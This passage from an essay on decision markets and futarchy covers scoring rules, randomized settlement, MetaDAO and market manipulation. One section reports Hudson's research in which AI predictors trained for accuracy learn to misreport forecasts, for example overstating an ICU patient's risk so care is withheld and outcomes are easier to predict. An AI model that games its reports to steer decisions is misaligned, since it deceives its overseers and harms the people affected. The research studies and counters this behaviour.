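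Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep such a promise and call the required behaviour "simply not credible". Once the market has closed, the manager knows which developer is better and has every reason to hire that one. The researchers think practical use of decision markets will probably require a more believable mechanism first. Their 2014 article relaxes the requirement slightly by letting the manager choose the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, but traders must still believe that none of the probabilities will be zero. I think this is a more serious obstacle than the budget, since an insurer can cover a large bill but can't make a manager hire the worse developer.

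### The payout theorem

In 2025, dynomight published an impossibility theorem with a similar proof. A trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the outcome is z. According to the theorem, no payout formula f(x, y, z) that refunds x whenever y is below a fixed threshold c can make traders always bid their true expectation of z.

Suppose two people are trading on whether a coin would land heads, in a market that refunds trades if it closes below a threshold. Both think there is an even chance that it will close above the threshold, in which case the coin would land heads 60% of the time. If it closes below, one thinks the chance of heads would be 20% and the other thinks 40%, so their overall estimates are 40% and 50%. But the same bid is best for both, because they disagree only about cases in which both would get a refund.

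The original proof assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome above the threshold. That was too weak, because a payout might also depend on the closing price or on how outcomes are spread around their average. The corrected version, which dynomight credits to Baram Sosis, assumes that the traders agree on the joint distribution of price and outcome above the threshold, and it reaches the same conclusion.

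Both theorems rely on the fact that a trader's pay can't depend on the results of an action nobody took. Chen and colleagues allow any decision rule and any scoring formula, not just refunds. But they represent a belief as a fixed set of probabilities for each action, which leaves out what an expert might learn from the closing price. dynomight considers only a single market with a fixed threshold and compulsory refunds, but allows the closing price to be evidence about the outcome, as it is when selection bias arises. Neither theorem applies if every action has some chance of being taken, because then no closing price makes a refund certain.

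Neither theorem shows that a market will choose the wrong action, because prices can be too high and still rank the options correctly. A commenter made this point to dynomight and added that in a real case the threshold is the price of a rival option. dynomight replied that the proof also works with a variable threshold, and cited the two-coin case as evidence that the ranking can fail. That is a good answer, but it relies on the example, not the theorem. Othman and Sandholm's market, where B wins at 0.80, is another example of the ranking failing.

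*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a more general impossibility result for forecasts that influence what they predict. Making the forecasts conditional can keep the correct answer from changing with the forecast, but the usual proper scoring rules still fail to elicit correct forecasts.

### Paying for a recommendation

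A decision maker who only wants to find the best action doesn't need honest forecasts for all the others. Chen and colleagues (2014) consider paying a single expert a percentage of the profit to recommend an action. The expert then also wants the most profitable action, so the decision maker can follow the advice every time. Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule of this general kind exists if and only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences over gambles. The condition holds for anyone who maximises expected profit, but not for anyone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take the better one.

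Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that, besides the recommendation itself, a decision maker can strictly reward an expert's honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of a particular outcome, encourages the expert to recommend actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while another is certain to lead to one bad outcome. A standard quadratic rule pays the expert 0.1 on average for an honest forecast of the first action's outcome and 1 for the second's, so the expert recommends the second action.

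The decision maker can learn the project's expected value by selling shares in it to the expert at a rising price. An expert who thinks a share will be worth $105 keeps buying until the next one costs more than that, so the decision maker can infer the estimate from the number of shares bought. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to make good recommendations.

With several experts, the design must prevent anyone from profiting if the project fails, which rules out short selling. Unlike a prediction market, it also can't generally pay experts according to how far their evidence moves the forecast, and it may have to pay experts whose evidence turns out to be useless. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the experts start from the same beliefs and that, for each expert, the others' evidence doesn't rule out any conclusion about the actions. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that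 each expert does best by being honest if the others are honest.

### Forecasting a proxy

Another approach is to score experts on something the decision can't affect. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), a company choosing between two product lines has its own noisy signal about one of them. Experts forecast that signal, and the company scores them on it whichever product it launches, so it can always choose the product that looks best.

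In the simulations, the signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who gives a product an 80% chance of success should therefore forecast a 60% chance of a positive signal (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6). A company that knows how likely the signal is to be positive in each case can convert that forecast back into an 80% chance of success. A company that doesn't must learn the relationship from repeated decisions, as the simulated company did. Its results came close to those of a statistical model with access to all the experts' information.

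The experts' signals and the company's must be related to success but otherwise independent. If the company's market research overstates one product's prospects and the experts know this, the scoring rewards them for predicting that overstated result. A company without its own signal can get one from an adviser by offering a share of the profit. It can also ask two people for signals and reward them when their reports agree, but it must then use their record on similar tasks to penalise blind agreement. Both methods fail if the people supplying the signals collude with those forecasting them.

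### Predictors scored against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) is mainly about AI systems that people might use as predictors. In one example, an intensive care unit must decide whether to give a patient extra care. The patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. A system rewarded for accuracy can report a 90% risk of death without the extra care and a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the system scores well because the outcome is easier to predict at a 90% risk than at a 20% risk.

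Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome no longer helps, since it raises everyone's score equally. The hospital judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best. If one predictor lies about the extra care, a rival can report the true 20%, so that the hospital provides the care and the rival outscores the liar. If a predictor instead makes a bad action look attractive, a rival can outscore it by forecasting that action honestly, even if the decision doesn't change.

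Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, without needing to randomize. Predictors may still be wrong about rejected actions. The decision maker can get honest forecasts for some of those too by randomizing only among actions it would be willing to take, so it never risks a disastrous one. Averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, but with three or more, a single honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest.

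In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks to predict the results of a decision maker's choices. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to manipulate the decisions, and the decision maker's gains soon levelled off. The gains kept rising under competitive scoring, which also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. That may be a reasonable approximation for two copies of one AI model, and the simulation also worked with slightly different predictions from the same network. But the assumption fits markets poorly, because traders are useful there because they know different things. Hudson leaves predictors with different information to future work.

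## Remedies and what they cost

Decision selection bias arises only when a decision draws on information that the price doesn't reflect, so the most direct remedy is to get that information into the price first. *Decision Selection Bias* gives Hanson's advice on how to do this. Organisations should publish what the decision-makers know, or let people who know it trade. They should measure prices over a short period announced in advance, so that the moment of decision is clear. They should also pay traders more for information just before that period begins, to bring out news that might otherwise arrive during it.

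The board that knows whether times are good or bad can solve the problem by disclosing what it knows. Insider trading helps less. A director who knows that the board will fire the CEO can profit by correcting the "fired" price but not the "kept" price, because the exchange will refund bets in the "kept" market. Unless other traders infer what the director knows, "fired" falls from 89 to 85 while "kept" stays at 116, which makes the comparison more misleading.

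Insiders with secrets can also keep critics out of the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a hypothetical proposer who asks an organisation to buy a $750,000 package with confidential terms, and who is buying the organisation's tokens at $1.02. A sceptic sees a 60% chance that the deal is bad and would leave the token worth 99.4 cents, and a 40% chance that it is good and would leave the token worth $1.08. The average is nearly $1.03, so $1.02 is not too high a price on those beliefs. Selling a million tokens at that price would lose the sceptic $8,400 on average, so the sceptic stays out. But a proposer with a worthless deal can buy at the same price and look the same as one with a good deal. This is an argument for disclosure over insider trading.

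### MetaDAO's three-day average

MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has run futarchy with real money since November 2023. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, a directory entry that summarises the platform's documentation, it has decided 96 proposals for 14 organisations. Each proposal opens a "pass" and a "fail" market in the organisation's token, and the platform reverses all trades in the losing market. Trading lasts three days, and average prices determine the result. An outsider's proposal passes if the "pass" price is at least 3% above the "fail" price, while a team's own proposal passes unless the "pass" price is more than 3% below the "fail" price. An older guide from MetaDAO gives a trading period of five days and a 5% margin.

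The period is known in advance, as Hanson advises, but it isn't short. Suppose a token is worth $1.00 if a proposal fails. If it passes, the token is worth $1.10 if a partner signs up and $0.90 if not, and the partner will announce its decision 60 hours into the 72-hour period. If traders expect the proposal to pass only with the partner on board, "pass" trades at $1.10 until the announcement. If the partner refuses, the price drops to $0.90 for the last 12 hours, but the average is still about $1.07, so the proposal passes even though it now lowers the token's value. Traders who foresee this will pay less than $1.10 at the start. They can't pay so little that the proposal is sure to fail without the partner, because it would then pass only with the partner, and "pass" would be worth $1.10 again.

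*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns that proposers could exploit this by submitting plans just before an important detail becomes known. If only the closing price counted, late news would do much less harm, since the market could reject the bad version once the news was out. But a closing price is easy to manipulate. MetaDAO limits how far its average price can move at each update, which reduces the effect of both last-minute spikes and last-minute news. Members of Kleros, a crypto arbitration project, faced the same choice in *KIP-84*, a proposal to lengthen a 24-hour price window to seven days, later revised to the last five days. One member objected that the real problem was low trading volume, which no window would fix.

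The moment of decision was not entirely clear either. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* (2024), an audit of MetaDAO's code, found that the average kept accumulating after trading was due to end, so a late price move could reverse the result until someone finalised it. MetaDAO accepted the risk for the time being. A disclosure published in Blockworks' *Token Transparency* also describes a group of keyholders who can overrule the market by cancelling or removing proposals. If they act on private information, the bias can return. The same filing lists Hanson as a paid adviser.

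MetaDAO's record can't show how large the bias is, because nobody sees what a token would have been worth under the rejected option and the platform does not reverse decisions at random to find out. Bailey's coin market is the most direct test so far, though Hanson has written that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

### Bets that count only after a coin flip

Randomization deals with information that nobody will disclose. In a 2006 article, Hanson imagined a decision-maker who commits to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Prices conditional on that roll and each result of the coin would then be enough to judge the policy. dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. On any roll from 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker can decide however they like, including by following the prices. On a 20, the bets count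 and the decision is made by coin flip.

Let R = 1 mean that the die shows 20, and let C be the action the coin selects. A bet on action a counts only if R = 1 and C = a, so its break-even price is

E[Y | R=1, C=a] = E[Y | do(A=a)].

The two sides are equal because neither the die nor the coin is connected to the state of the world. The board can act on any information it has in the other 19 cases, since those cases no longer affect anyone's profit. In the worked example, the prices become 105 for firing and 100 for keeping. Coin B is worth 59 cents even if the organiser will reveal what it is before the decision. The design also removes the reward for misreporting, since no trader can change which bets will count by moving a price.

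Traders have to believe that the decision-maker will follow the result of the coin flip, and some decisions are too dangerous to randomize. dynomight, for example, hopes that NATO will not randomize whether to impose a no-fly zone. Randomizing may also change the action itself. Investors who know that a CEO was removed at random may react differently from investors who think the board lost patience.

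The design is better suited to medical and social research, which already uses random choices. dynomight suggests collecting a hundred proposals for expensive randomized trials and opening a market on the result of each. The funder would run a random 5% of them as written, which would still be useful trials, and refund the bets on the rest. It would then use the market prices to choose another 10% to fund. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* reports a small test of the idea. A blogger opened play-money markets on randomized self-experiments, ran two of the experiments, and scored the forecasts. The figure in the title is equivalent to odds of about 1.8 to 1, and the blogger calls the calculation "very bad statistical practice".

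### Random decisions with ordinary settlement

Occasional randomization helps much less if every bet on the chosen action still counts. Suppose the board tosses a coin 5% of the time and otherwise decides as before. Its chance of firing in bad times falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and its chance in good times rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Almost all firings still reflect the board's judgement, so the prices hardly move. In general, if a share ε of decisions is random, the part of the price gap that comes from selection shrinks by the factor 1 − ε. In this example, that part starts at 32 points and the true effect is 5, so the board would have to toss a coin in more than 84% of cases for the "fired" price to be higher.

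Hanson has proposed a less demanding remedy, in which a futarchy would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted and would never adopt a change at random. He expects this to give good estimates conditional on rejection, leaving only a possible bias in the estimates conditional on adoption. But if all bets settle as usual, too few rejections would be random to support that expectation. If 50 of 100 proposals would otherwise pass, the futarchy would randomly reject an average of 2.5 of them and reject the other 50 in the ordinary way, so fewer than one rejection in twenty would be random.

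A commenter asked Hanson whether the market would need to be conditional on the rejection being random. It would, and with that change the idea works better than he claims. The board in the example fires half the time, so it fits the same arithmetic:

| Design | "Fired" price | "Kept" price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 89 | 116 |
| 5% of decisions random, bets settle as usual | 89.8 | 115.2 |
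| 5% of firings cancelled, bets settle as usual | 89 | 114.5 |
| 5% of firings cancelled, "kept" bets count only then | 89 | 84 |
| Bets count only after a coin flip | 105 | 100 |

In the fourth row, the difference between the two prices is the correct 5, even though neither price is a causal estimate. Both prices now refer to occasions when the board wanted to fire, nine in ten of them in bad times, so the evidence about the economy cancels out. The difference measures the effect of firing on those occasions only, so the board can't use it to judge whether it should have fired someone it decided to keep.

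Losing 5% of good changes usually does less harm than adopting bad ones at random. But what counts as a change depends partly on wording. Rejecting an emergency bailout during a bank run is a drastic act, even if it counts as doing nothing under the rules.

### Larger bets on unlikely actions

dynomight's bet re-weighting keeps more of the decisions in the market's hands. Scott Alexander, a blogger, had suggested using markets to predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter after reading their appeal. If he reads only appeals priced above 25%, refunds inflate the prices, as they did for the scanned coin.

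Under re-weighting, Alexander reads every appeal whose market closes above 25%, and the bets settle at face value. Below 25%, he rolls a ten-sided die and reads the appeal only on a 10, but the bets are then ten times as large. Someone who stood to win $1 or lose $4 now stands to win $10 or lose $40, but the bet is a tenth as likely to count. Their expected profit is the same on either side of the threshold, so they have no reason to push the price across it. This is inverse-probability scoring applied to bets, and it also requires every action to have some chance of being taken. It suits appeals because reading a bad one wastes only a few minutes.

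### What rare settlement costs traders

The coin flip makes prices reflect causal effects but leaves traders little reason to correct errors in them. If 5% of markets settle and a coin picks between two actions, a bet on one action counts 2.5% of the time. A trader who finds a contract priced 4 cents too low can therefore expect to make only 0.1 cents on it. If the contract costs 60 cents and the die roll is a month away, the trader gives up 0.2 cents in interest at 4% a year, which is twice the expected profit.

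*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* makes this complaint about ordinary conditional markets. In its example, a contract worth 80 cents is priced at 50 and has an even chance of being refunded. The trader expects to gain 15 cents but gives up roughly 11 cents of interest over five years. A 50% refund rate therefore weakens the incentive to trade, while a 97.5% rate can leave the market with no traders.

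An exchange could pay interest on the money it holds. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports an experiment in which pricing errors were largest in markets with distant payoffs and no interest on positions. Paying interest reduced those errors to about the level seen in short-term markets, though the effect of a long horizon was smaller than earlier theory had predicted. Interest compensates traders for waiting, but not for research that will probably earn them nothing.

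Larger subsidies can give traders a reason to do the research. Suppose only one market in a thousand settles, and a sponsor wants traders to expect $10,000 in profit from correcting prices. The sponsor can put up $10 million and get it back whenever the bets are cancelled, so the expected cost is still $10,000. But tying up $10 million for a month at 4% a year costs about $33,000 in interest. An insurer could promise the money instead, for slightly more than $10,000, and spread its risk over many independent draws.

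Better still, a sponsor could open a thousand markets at once and announce that only one, chosen at random, will settle. The same $10 million can then back all of them, and traders can stake the same dollar in each, because only one market will pay out. This requires a thousand decisions, and people willing to let any one of them be decided at random. It also favours firms that can follow hundreds of questions over specialists who understand one.

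"Lottery collateral" does a similar job for the individual trader. A provider sells claims that pay $1 only if the draw makes a particular market count. If that happens 0.5% of the time, each claim should cost about half a cent, and a trader can use it as security for a full dollar of bets. Letting people place orders without money would be cheaper, but some would default, and an order that costs nothing is poor evidence of what the trader believes. With lottery collateral, the money is available if the market counts, provided that the seller of the claims can pay. Sellers can cover their payouts more easily if they sell claims on markets that never settle together.

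The securities designed by Wang and Pfeiffer achieve the same result without refunds, by dividing the payout by the action's probability. A 60-cent security on an action with a 2.5% chance would pay $40, and a trader would again gain 4 cents on average from a 4-cent mispricing. The buyer can't lose more than the purchase price, but the seller must be able to pay the $40.

### Pork, Inc.

The commentator behind the Bronze Bull argues that randomized settlement turns a market into an auction of influence. Two firms, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy, want a government contract worth B to the winner. Honest Little Guy would do more for national welfare, but Pork has more money. The bets count in a share ε = 0.01 of cases. In the rest, officials pick the firm with the higher price with probability α = 0.8. If Pork keeps its own price on top and loses L whenever its bets count, its expected gain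 is

(1 − ε)αB − εL/2.

Pork comes out ahead until L reaches 2(1 − ε)αB/ε, which is about 158 times the value of the contract.

This formula attributes every contract Pork wins to the manipulation. If officials would have picked Pork 20% of the time anyway, the limit falls to about 119 times. The formula also treats L as the money Pork commits, but a buyer who overpays for a contract loses only the excess, so Pork could take even larger positions than the argument implies.

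A loss of 158B is less alarming given that its probability is only 0.5%, which makes the expected loss 0.79B. A manipulator in an ordinary futarchy would also give up most of the prize to win it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes someone who wants a needless $1 million payment from an organisation and must overpay by 4 cents a token to get it approved. The scheme is profitable until other traders have sold them 25 million tokens. Randomization leaves the manipulator's budget about the same, but honest traders must take positions 200 times as large to earn the same expected profit from opposing the manipulation. They can afford to if lottery collateral is available at half a cent on the dollar, but Pork probably wins if they must deposit the full amount.

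The same commentator also claims that traders will return to conditional pricing as soon as officials use the prices in any regular way, but this doesn't follow. Officials follow the prices only when the exchange refunds every bet, so a trader who cares only about the bet gains nothing by predicting what they will do. Pork-barrel interests distort the price because they want the contract, which is a stake outside the market. The remedy for this distortion is to give other traders enough money and reason to trade against them.

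Futarchies that settle bets in the usual way have the same problem and one more. A commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup* noticed that someone who wants a proposal to pass can sometimes manipulate only the "fail" market, at no risk, much as the expert talked down developer B. Under randomized settlement, those bets would count as often as any others. In a case reported in August 2026, someone proposed on MetaDAO to take about $1.5 million from the treasury of a project called Umbra. Traders rejected the proposal, though one news outlet thought the margin was not enormous.

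In a laboratory experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating anything.

### Close elections and control variables

The outcome of a very close election is nearly random, which makes it a substitute for choosing a president by coin flip, something nobody will do. Hanson has suggested markets that count only if the vote is almost even. Their estimates then apply only to close elections, which may differ from other elections. For example, dynomight imagines a candidate who attacks the legitimacy of any narrow defeat. Riots would follow if the rival barely won, so the market's estimate for the rival would include harm that a clear victory would have avoided.

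Using control variables requires no randomness. An exchange could run four markets on a company's shares, one for each combination of firing or keeping the CEO and recession or no recession. In the worked example, splitting the markets by good and bad times gives the right answer, 125 against 120 in good times and 85 against 80 in bad times. But the organiser has to control for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and nothing that the decision affects. If the new CEO might cause the bad times, separating them out hides part of the damage. dynomight, who came up with the idea, advises against using it.

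### Forecasting the price on election eve

On 30 January 2026, Hanson added a link to a solution that Alexander had proposed in *Mantic Monday*. Alexander keeps the usual conditional markets on how the economy will do under each party, and adds secondary markets on what those prices will be the day before the election. In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil. Without oil, GDP grows 5% if the Democrat wins and 2% if the Republican wins, and the two are equally likely to win. With oil, GDP grows 10% under the Democrat and 7% under the Republican, and the Republican has a 90% chance of winning.

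The Democrat is better by 3 points either way. Today's conditional prices are about 5.3% and 3.9%, a gap of only 1.4 points, because a Republican victory is a sign of oil. By election eve, everyone will know about the oil, and the prices will be 10% and 7% or 5% and 2%. The secondary markets average these using the plain 25% chance of oil, which gives 6.25% and 3.25%, and the full 3 points reappear. In symbols, with x for the news available on election eve, they estimate

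Σ P(x) × E[Y | A=a, x].

This is the standard statistical adjustment for a confounder. It works because the secondary bets pay out no matter who wins, so refunds don't determine which cases count.

The method removes only the bias from news that becomes public before election eve. Alexander admits that voters might each know that their own finances are improving before any statistic shows it, but he thinks this example is a stretch. In other settings, decision-makers have much more private information. If the board privately knows the state of the economy, the conditional prices on the eve of its decision will still be 89 and 116, and a secondary market that forecasts them accurately will still give a biased estimate of the decision's effect.

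Secondary markets are also affected by any weakness in the prices they forecast. When one candidate is almost certain to lose, bets on the economy under that candidate will almost certainly be refunded, so few people will bother to correct the price. Anyone holding a large secondary bet could then profit by moving that price on the last day. The average can also be a poor guide to the decision. For the stimulus that helps only in bad times, the secondary prices would be equal if good and bad times were equally likely, while the conditional prices just before the decision would show whether to use it.
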